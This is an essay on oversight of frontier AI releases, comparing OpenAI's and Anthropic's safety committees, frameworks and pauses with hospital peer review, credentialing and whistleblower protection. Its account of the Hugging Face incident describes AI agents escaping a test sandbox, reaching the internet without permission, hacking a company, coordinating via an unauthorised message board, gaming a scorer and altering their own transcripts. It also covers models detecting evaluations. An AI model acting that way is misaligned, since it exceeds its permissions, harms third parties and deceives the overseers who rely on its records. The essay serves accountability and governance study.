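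The undisclosed scope of the approval right could be the easiest problem to fix. The company and the nonprofit could publish their contract and the 2024 document. The memorandum also requires a public report on OpenAI's mission at least once a year, and OpenAI could use that report to explain how the committee has used its powers. The report must demonstrate progress towards the mission, but the memorandum does not specifically require an account of the committee's decisions. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and none had appeared when the critics wrote in September.

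### A voluntary framework and an enforceable one

OpenAI has two frameworks that could give someone grounds to stop a model, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* is stricter in several respects but mostly voluntary. OpenAI can face penalties under California's frontier AI law if it does not follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
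|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models covered | Models in development, internal use or release | Mainly released models; some internal use |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
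| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is a fair description of the change to the rule for halting development. Both documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the older one, the Preparedness Framework, requires development to halt at that level. The description is less fair to the range of harms covered, because the newer framework applies to much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

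Neither framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision. The newer framework refers readers to the appendix of the older one for details of who approves deployment. OpenAI could therefore change part of its decision process by rewriting a voluntary document, although it would have to notify the attorney general of any material cut in the committee's authority. Material updates to the newer framework go to the committee "for oversight", which suggests that the committee reviews them but does not have to approve them.

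OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, May 2026). By August the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. It does not replace the April 2025 framework.

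### Who ordered the August pause

OpenAI's largest known safety halt affected training rather than a release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and gradually resumed the work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

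OpenAI separately concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks.

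The available evidence suggests that management decided to pause training. OpenAI's two August announcements use "we" throughout and do not name a committee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Altman defended it as something OpenAI had always said it would do if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee may have been consulted or pressed for a pause in private, but no public account credits it with the decision. Its announced role was to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

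OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of Astra is no clearer about who approved the model. It describes new safeguards, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use, but does not mention the committee. Kolter had testified in May, so neither of his two requests for delay could have concerned this release.

The committee's power to order such a pause is also uncertain. The memorandum lets it oversee safety in the development and deployment of models, and approve related company actions. That could cover training. But the memorandum expressly mentions stopping only the release of models or AI systems. If management refused to stop a training run, the committee would have to argue that a pause was one of the safeguards it could require. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

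The Preparedness Framework gave management a reason to act, because it requires OpenAI to halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that the framework was supposed to contain those safeguards in advance, and that OpenAI was improvising them after the danger appeared. OpenAI could reply that its August announcements specified the new requirements and that work resumed only under them. Either way, OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided which work met them, so a commitment of this kind can make managers stop but leaves them considerable control over how long the halt lasts.

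A new rule at OpenAI gives employees below top management the power to halt work. The company's monitoring system now pages its safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the warning is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles the emergency suspension of a surgeon, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify who may restart the activity.

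### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer jointly decided whether a model had adequate safeguards and could be deployed. The responsible scaling officer is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

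The policy made the officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions, so the officer could delay a model by refusing. A founder may be freer than an ordinary employee to disagree with the chief executive. But the officer belongs to management and shares its interest in the company's success, so the role is a check within management rather than a release veto in the sense used here.

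If the two executives decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They did not need approval from either body. The board could still have ordered the chief executive to wait, as any board can, but it would have had to act on its own initiative.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors' interests from overriding its public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. If they thought management was releasing dangerous models, they could choose directors willing to restrain or replace the chief executive. That might change the company's direction over months or years, but it would be a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the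 trustees' consent.

A company can easily change its own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to remove a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

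The argument is reasonable if the developer that pauses is more careful than its competitors and would lose influence by stopping. But every company can believe this about itself, and a commitment that depends on what rivals do gives little protection when companies are racing each other. Anthropic's position does allow for a coordinated halt, and in June the company published a call for a global pause in AI development, according to the same report.

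The revision also shows a weakness in the trust, whose trustees could give their opinion on removing the pause commitment but could not veto the change. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed policy changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. In August, when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios).

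Three months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a model's training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

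Amodei's announcement indicates that management made these decisions, and in February Anthropic had dropped the commitment that might once have required a pause. Others inside Anthropic could have forced a similar delay only less directly. The board could have ordered Amodei to delay, the trustees could have tried to change the board, and the responsible scaling officer could have withheld approval. Employees who tested the models could have urged any of them to act, but had no vote.

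Ending the pauses also depends mainly on management. The training delay has an approximate end date, and the release pause lasts until Anthropic judges that its filters have improved enough. Unless the later revisions changed the 2025 approval rules, Amodei and the responsible scaling officer could resume releases after informing the board and the trust, without needing either to agree.

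## What the deciding body can verify for itself

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members first have to learn of a reason to. They can ask for more data, and often have, but only about problems they already suspect. The answers come from the company that wants to release the model.

Verified information is evidence that the deciding body has obtained or checked itself, rather than a summary from the people it oversees. Whether evidence counts as verified depends on who produces it, who can inspect the original, and who finds out when something is missing.

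A laboratory's report on the tissue a surgeon removed is stronger evidence than the surgeon's own account of the operation, because the laboratory has no stake in the result. Access to original records is useful even if reviewers seldom use it, because anyone who writes a summary knows it might be checked. Omissions are the hardest to detect. A reader can check a false statement against the records, but a summary that omits an incident gives the reader no reason to look for it. To find the omission, the reader needs a list made by someone else, such as an operating theatre schedule, which shows that an operation took place even if the surgeon never wrote it up.

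### How hospitals check their doctors

Patient records do fairly well on all three tests. The doctor under review writes part of the record, but nurses, laboratories and other doctors write the rest, mostly before anyone knows the case will be disputed. Reviewers from the medical staff can read the original and can use bills and admission lists to find cases with no proper record. The charts at Redding Medical Center were good enough to raise Patrick Campbell's suspicions, but the committee that should have read them rarely met.

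Hospitals ask the state licensing board to confirm a doctor's licence rather than relying on the copy the doctor sends, and they check medical training with the school or programme that provided it. Checking with the source works well for facts that an official body records and has no reason to hide.

References are less reliable, because people who know about a problem may not disclose it. In 2001 Kadlec Medical Center, a hospital in Washington State, was considering an application for privileges from Robert Berry, an anaesthetist. His former partners in Louisiana had dismissed him that year for working while impaired. Two of them still recommended him warmly, and the Louisiana hospital where he had worked answered Kadlec's detailed questions with little more than his dates on staff. A year later, a patient in his care suffered severe brain damage during a routine operation. In *Kadlec Medical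 Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), a federal appeals court held the partners liable for their misleading references but found that the Louisiana hospital had no duty to volunteer what it knew.

The Joint Commission also requires hospitals to review each doctor's results continuously, instead of waiting until privileges come up for renewal, but many struggle to do it. Of the 2,076 hospital surveys that Vargas counts for 2025, 973 found faults in the medical staff's work, and three of the ten most common faults concerned this continuous review. Some hospitals had no clear process, and others had no data for some practitioners, including those who saw few patients or worked by video. Many collected the same figures for every specialty, such as length of stay, readmissions and how promptly doctors completed their records, which are little help in judging whether a radiologist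 reads scans correctly. Some had no objective data and relied on a department head's opinion or a checklist.

Lapses in basic checks also joined the ten most common faults in 2025: late or missing licence checks, and failures to consult the National Practitioner Data Bank when renewing privileges.

These figures do not measure how many doctors were unsafe, because a finding can concern a single incomplete file. But the three faults in continuous review were also among the ten most common in 2024, so the problem persists. One clear strength of the inspections is that somebody outside the hospital noticed that the data were missing, as federal inspectors did at All Children's Hospital.

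### A register that depends on hospitals to report

The National Practitioner Data Bank opened in 1990 under the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. Congress provided for it partly to stop doctors from escaping a bad record by moving to another state. Insurers and others who pay malpractice claims must report the payments, and licensing boards must report disciplinary actions. A hospital must report any action over a doctor's competence or conduct that limits the doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, and any doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation.

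Hospitals have to consult the Data Bank when a doctor applies to join the staff and every two years afterwards. If a hospital does not do so and a patient later sues, the law presumes that the hospital knew what was in the Data Bank about the doctor, so hospitals have a good reason to check.

The law has been less successful at making hospitals report. *Hospital Peer Review and the National Practitioner Data Bank* (Baldwin et al., 1999) found that about two-thirds of the hospitals it studied reported no action against a doctor's privileges between 1991 and 1995. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 49 per cent of hospitals had never reported such an action by the end of 2007. Before the Data Bank opened, the federal government expected about 5,000 of these reports a year, but the average over its first 17 years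 was about 650.

Some of the hospitals that never filed a report were probably small ones that had no serious case, but that is harder to believe of nearly half the country's hospitals over 17 years. A hospital can lawfully avoid a report by suspending a doctor for 30 days or less, or by letting a doctor leave quietly before an investigation begins. It can also break the rule. The Louisiana hospital that gave Kadlec only Berry's dates had not reported him to the Data Bank either.

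A hospital that consults the Data Bank can therefore trust a report more than the absence of one. Malpractice payments partly fill the gap because insurers report them whether or not the hospital wants them to. An inspector could also compare the two kinds of report and ask why a hospital whose doctors had many malpractice payments had never restricted any of them.

### What peer review privilege hides

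State laws generally keep the discussions and records of peer review committees out of malpractice suits. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), an early case on this peer review privilege, a federal judge refused to let a dead patient's estate see the minutes of staff meetings about the death. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticise colleagues frankly if their remarks could be used against those colleagues in court. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because the discussions are secret.

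Peer review privilege usually does not cover the patient's own chart. A patient who suspects a mistake can pay an expert to read the same chart the committee read. But the patient cannot learn whether the committee had already reviewed several similar cases and thought the surgeon was at fault. The hospital may therefore know of a pattern that patients cannot see from their own cases.

Florida's voters weakened this secrecy in 2004 with a constitutional amendment that gives patients access to records of mistakes and other harmful incidents. That access did not expose the problems in the heart unit at All Children's, perhaps because parents would not ask for records unless they already suspected a mistake. Reporters at the Tampa Bay Times found the rise in deaths using the admissions data that Florida hospitals must send to the state. Those data do not include what doctors said in meetings,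 so publishing them does not discourage candour, and they cover cases that nobody at the hospital chose to review.

### What OpenAI's committee receives

When OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent body in September 2024, it said its members would be "briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations for major releases. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), they would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can now observe the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

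Most of this evidence comes from management. Contact with safety teams is the best part of the arrangement because members hear from people who have seen the tests themselves, though those people still work for the company. The 2024 announcement does not mention any right to open test results or logs without asking.

Briefings before major releases also give the committee no regular occasion to hear about models that OpenAI never intends to release. Such a model was the main cause of the Hugging Face incident.

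### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, were taking a cybersecurity test. An agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a task with little human direction. These agents ran on two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August. The other, a research prototype for internal use, did most of the damage.

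OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The table follows the report's chronology, except for the last row, which relies on a statement an OpenAI spokesperson gave to Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a message for other agents, the start of an unauthorised message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
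| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, and some of the messages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The software service that carried the messages failed, and OpenAI rebuilt it | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, but leaders of incident response did not know about the message board |
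| July 7 | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests | The staff running the tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected | Hugging Face knew of the attack; neither company knew whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the attack to its agents | Security staff, who then informed Hugging Face; executives received regular reports during the response |
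| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident | The public |
| July 24 | OpenAI announced that the committee was overseeing its review | The Safety and Security Committee, by this date at the latest |

The committee therefore knew of the incident within days of its discovery. No public account establishes whether anyone had told the committee about the events of May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain raised this question in September and asked the company to disclose how it had kept the committee informed. OpenAI's technical report describes the committee's role in general terms but gives no dates for briefings.

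The committee probably did not know about the message board before the attack. The on-call staff found it on June 27, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it. The committee, made up of outside directors, was unlikely to know more than they did unless one of the teams that had seen the messages told it directly.

This could happen without anyone deceiving the committee. Each group saw part of the problem and dealt with that part. The internal team noticed odd behaviour in May, the staff judged in June that the test could go on, and the responders repaired a broken service in July. OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The warnings at All Children's also did not reach the board.

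On September 29, the New York Times published a less innocent account, reporting that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages. If the account is right, management knew of a general weakness in monitoring before it knew of any attack, and a committee with power over releases should hear about that kind of dispute.

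Management did not have all the facts either, so better briefings would not have been enough. OpenAI often monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about a task, for signs of misconduct. According to Not For Private Gain, the company has acknowledged that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI learned of its own attack only after the victim announced it.

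The attack was also one of many incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more on September 16 and began introducing a new process for employees to report safety problems. Two months later, California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

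California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the suit concerned something "every major AI lab" faced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives that reply some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's reply does not address the complaint about withheld information. If a state with subpoena power received so little, part-time directors who rely on briefings may not have seen much more.

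### Outside investigators and the terms of their access

OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The company let the investigators, who took no payment, question staff and read more than a thousand complete transcripts, which record what an agent thought and did.

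OpenAI's report presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the test solutions. After reading the originals, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already found a way to produce the required answers and were worried that the scorer would detect how they had got them. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

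OpenAI controlled what the investigators could study. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They could therefore describe what the agents did in the week of the attack, but not why staff let the tests continue in June or what the committee knew. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text. The investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and stated that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a valuable safeguard that other companies should accept, but it cannot make up for questions the investigators did not have permission to ask.

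Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigating models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions risks helping the company defend itself. They have a point about this case. The transcripts show why the agents attacked, but to find out why the tests resumed on July 7, an investigator would need emails, minutes and interviews with managers.

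According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for an investigation to be thorough, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reconstruct incidents from complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the following month OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

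Hospital inspectors have a stronger position than evaluators invited by an AI company, because a hospital that refuses inspection risks its Medicare income. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to invite the evaluator again, so evaluators who want to keep their access may soften their criticism, even if the company doesn't pay them.

### Models that alter records or suspect a test

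Access to original records is less useful if the subject of the review can change them. In a hospital, a doctor might falsify a chart, but the laboratory and the nurses keep their own records. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to change the transcripts of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a person reading the altered parts would also have been misled.

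The volume of material is another obstacle. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, far more than a director could read, so the investigators needed AI tools to sort them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the tools used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". So even a committee with full access to the logs would need technical staff who could check a sample by hand and test the tools against it.

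Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. Good results would then be weak evidence of safety, even if the testers were honest and the committee had read every page.

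A model can recognise an outside evaluator's test as easily as the company's, so using an outside evaluator does not solve this problem. Continuous review in hospitals is a better precedent. A surgeon may take extra care while a colleague watches the first few operations, so the medical staff should also look at results from ordinary work over the following years. An AI company can similarly examine logs of how a model behaves in daily use inside the company before release. Chan made the related criticism that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

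Ordinary use is also limited as evidence, because a model may never get a chance to do something dangerous in a few weeks of office work. A company cannot wait for a disaster to learn what the model would do. The committee needs both kinds of evidence, and should be most concerned when they disagree.

### What a company could copy and what needs an outside body

| Hospital practice | Equivalent for AI | Who could set it up |
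|---|---|---|
| Patient records with several authors | Logs of every test, kept where models and project teams cannot change them | The company |
| Checking credentials at their source | Test results that go straight from testers to the committee's own staff | The company |
| Continuous review of each doctor | Regular review of each model's behaviour in internal use | The company |
| The National Practitioner Data Bank | A shared register of serious incidents | An outside body |
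| Inspection by accreditors and governments | Inspectors who choose which records to open | An outside body |
| Peer review privilege | Legal protection for candid internal reviews | Legislators and courts |

The most useful change inside a company would be a complete list of tests. The system that starts each test could automatically add an entry before anyone knows the result, then record every alert and decision to continue. The committee's staff could then see tests that the company abandoned or left out of a briefing. With such a list, the staff at OpenAI would have seen the alert of June 27, the advice to let the test run, and the failure of the service a week later. They might still have misjudged the danger, but they could have asked about it before the tests resumed on July 7.

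Staff should also have to report some events to the committee without first judging their importance, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI is developing a protocol with severity levels that will determine when employees must escalate a problem and who may pause or restart the work. Its technical report lists four parts of this protocol, none of which is a duty to inform the committee. Adding one would take little effort, although a threshold would also give people a reason to stay just below it, as hospitals can by limiting suspensions to 30 days.

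These measures leave the company in control of the evidence. Its engineers run the logging system, and its management could narrow the committee's access or move some work to a system that the list does not cover, which directors could not easily detect. Someone outside the company has to be able to check that the list is complete, for example by comparing it with the company's records of computing use. This check would be of little use if the company chose the dates and documents, so an inspector would probably need legal authority to see documents the company did not offer.

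Someone outside the companies also has to keep the shared register of incidents, because the companies compete with one another and have little reason to share their own failures. The Data Bank's record suggests that requiring companies to report would not be enough, so the register should also accept reports from people the companies don't control, including the victims of an attack. The Data Bank similarly receives reports of malpractice payments from insurers, whether or not the hospital has disciplined the doctor. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

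Legal privilege is the hospital practice to copy most cautiously. Testers may write more frankly if their opinions cannot become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI's investigation already relied on outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, which can bring some findings under the lawyers' privilege. A new privilege for safety reviews should cover what employees say about an incident, but the committee and regulators should still have access to the logs and the fact that it happened. Otherwise a company could withhold the record of a dangerous test by discussing it in a privileged review.

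## Protection from dismissal for those who object

Better records help only if the people who read them are willing to refuse approval. If management can dismiss a reviewer who refuses, it can get around the veto by appointing someone who will approve the release. It may rarely need to do this, because employees who have seen a colleague dismissed for objecting may approve the next model against their own judgement.

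Job security also protects reviewers who are careless, obstructive or wrong. Hospitals have the same problem with doctors, and they have traditionally handled it by allowing a hospital to take away a doctor's privileges only after it has given its reasons and defended them before other doctors.

### How a doctor contests the loss of privileges

A doctor who loses privileges at one hospital may struggle to find work at another, because the hospital usually has to report the decision to the state medical board and the National Practitioner Data Bank. A refusal of privileges can therefore end a career, as the Supreme Court of California recognised in *Mileikowsky v. West Hills Hosp.* (2009).

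California wrote its hearing procedure into statute in 1989. The hospital must first tell the doctor what the reviewers propose and why. The doctor can then demand a hearing, which should begin within 60 days, and each side can inspect and copy the other's relevant documents. The case goes either to an arbitrator whom both sides accept or to an unbiased panel that includes someone from the doctor's specialty where feasible. The statute excludes anyone who would profit directly from the result or who has already acted as accuser or investigator in the case. Such a rule might have kept a partner in the competing clinic from chairing Timothy Patrick's hearing in Astoria.

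At the hearing, each side can call witnesses and cross-examine the other's. If the doctor already has privileges, the reviewers must persuade the panel that the restriction is reasonable, while new applicants must prove their fitness. The panel gives a written decision that connects its conclusion to the evidence. A doctor who loses can usually appeal to the hospital's board and then to a court. Under the California Business and Professions Code (2009), the doctor can also inspect the medical board's file, except for details that would identify an informant, and add a statement that the board must keep in the file.

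Gil Mileikowsky, a gynaecologist, brought the case that settled who controls this procedure. In 2001 he applied to West Hills Hospital in Los Angeles to renew his privileges and add obstetrics. The hospital's reviewers recommended refusing the application. They alleged that he had concealed losing his privileges at one hospital and had described a suspension at another as a voluntary resignation. They also alleged that he had tried to perform a caesarean section without obstetric privileges, on a patient who had asked him to stay away.

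Mileikowsky requested a hearing in May 2002, but for months he refused to hand over documents about his suspension at yet another hospital. The medical executive committee had appointed a hearing officer, who cancelled the hearing in March 2003 because of his refusal. The hospital's board upheld the cancellation.

The Supreme Court ruled that only the panel of doctors, not the hearing officer or the board, could end the hearing. The statute lets a hearing officer preside but not vote, and an officer who cancels the hearing in effect decides the case in the accusers' favor. The board had to give great weight to the peer reviewers' actions, but it had given them none. The court also pointed to an earlier case in which a board might have wanted to remove a doctor because his clinics competed with the hospital's owner.

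Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, arguing that an obstructive doctor could now drag out a review and delay the report to the medical board. Mileikowsky was a good example of the risk. Courts or hearing officers had already ended two of his other cases because of similar conduct. The majority replied that a hospital could suspend a dangerous doctor at once, and that a panel could draw conclusions from a refusal to cooperate.

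Mileikowsky won the right to a hearing almost seven years after he asked for one. His privileges at West Hills had expired long before, so the right did not keep him at work during the dispute.

A hospital can also act against a doctor before any hearing. Horvitz & Levy's *The California peer review statute preempts common law fair procedure guarantees* (2024) describes a case in which a medical staff suspended a doctor without notice because it feared for patients' safety. She resigned and sued, but lost. The appeals court held that the statute was the only source of procedural rights in hospital peer review, so judges could not add protections from older case law.

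### The federal shield for reviewers

The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gives hospitals a reason to hold hearings, though it does not require them to. It shields the hospital and its reviewers from most claims for damages if they meet four conditions. They must reasonably believe that the action will improve care, make a reasonable effort to obtain the facts, give the doctor adequate notice and a fair procedure, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the action. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

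A hospital that follows a model procedure in the Act is sure to meet the procedural condition. Under that model, the hospital must give the doctor at least 30 days to request a hearing, and at least 30 days' notice of the hearing date, with a list of witnesses. Nobody who decides the case may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The doctor has the right to bring a lawyer, question witnesses and receive a written recommendation with reasons.

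The shield covers only damages, so a court can still order a hospital to restore a doctor's privileges. It does not cover civil rights claims. A doctor who loses a frivolous or bad-faith lawsuit may have to pay the reviewers' legal costs. California opted out of the Act's peer review provisions in favour of its own statute, partly to spell out the protections for both sides more carefully.

The Act gives little protection to a doctor who suspects that a review is retaliation. In *Austin v. McNamara* (1992), a federal appeals court held that reviewers' hostility towards a surgeon was irrelevant if the facts gave them reasonable grounds to act. Most busy surgeons have some cases that look bad in hindsight, so a hospital that wants to punish a critic may be able to find such grounds.

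### Doctors who report unsafe care

Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code prohibits a hospital from retaliating against patients, employees or members of the medical staff for complaining about the quality of care to the hospital, its medical staff, an accreditor or the government. If the hospital knew of a complaint and acted against the person who made it within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation and the hospital has to rebut that presumption. A doctor who wins may regain privileges and recover lost income and legal costs. The statute did not protect members of the medical staff until 2008, and retaliation laws elsewhere that cover only employees can still leave out independent doctors.

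Mark Fahlen, a kidney specialist in Modesto, California, had complained about nurses whose care he thought poor. The hospital's medical executive committee recommended against renewing his privileges. A panel of doctors found for him after a hearing, but the board still refused to renew his privileges. In *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals* (2014), the state's Supreme Court let him sue for retaliation without first getting a court to set aside the board's decision. He needed this separate claim because winning the hearing had not saved his privileges. The court did not decide whether the hospital had retaliated.

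The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, also from 1986, comes closer to protecting a veto. It requires a hospital to have a signed certificate that the benefits outweigh the risks before transferring an unstable emergency patient who has not asked to move. The Act also forbids the hospital to penalise a doctor who refuses to authorise the transfer, but administrators can still look for another doctor who will sign.

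### When privileges end with the job

Hearing rights protect a doctor's privileges but not their salary, so they do not stop a hospital from ending an employed doctor's contract. A doctor who keeps those privileges can in principle continue treating patients there independently, but few employed doctors have a private practice to fall back on.

A doctor's contract may provide that hospital privileges end when the contract does, often with a waiver of any hearing. California's statutory right to a hearing may not help, because it applies when a proposed action would require a report to the medical board. If the hospital cites no fault in the doctor's care or conduct, it may have nothing to report. The hospital then does not have to prove anything, and the doctor has a reason to leave quietly because no damaging entry goes into the Data Bank. The doctor's only remaining protection may be a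 retaliation claim.

Most safety staff at American AI companies start from a similar position. In every state except Montana, the default rule is employment at will, under which an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Researchers with rare skills may find new jobs more easily than a surgeon in a small town, so dismissal may harm them less, but the company still loses the person who objected.

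### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that examined the agents' behaviour. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

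OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

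OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the outside investigation who was then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs. It also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had other reasons to worry about secrecy.

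The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it had dismissed him for how he handled communication with METR, which was his job. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. The three researchers' joint letter states that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

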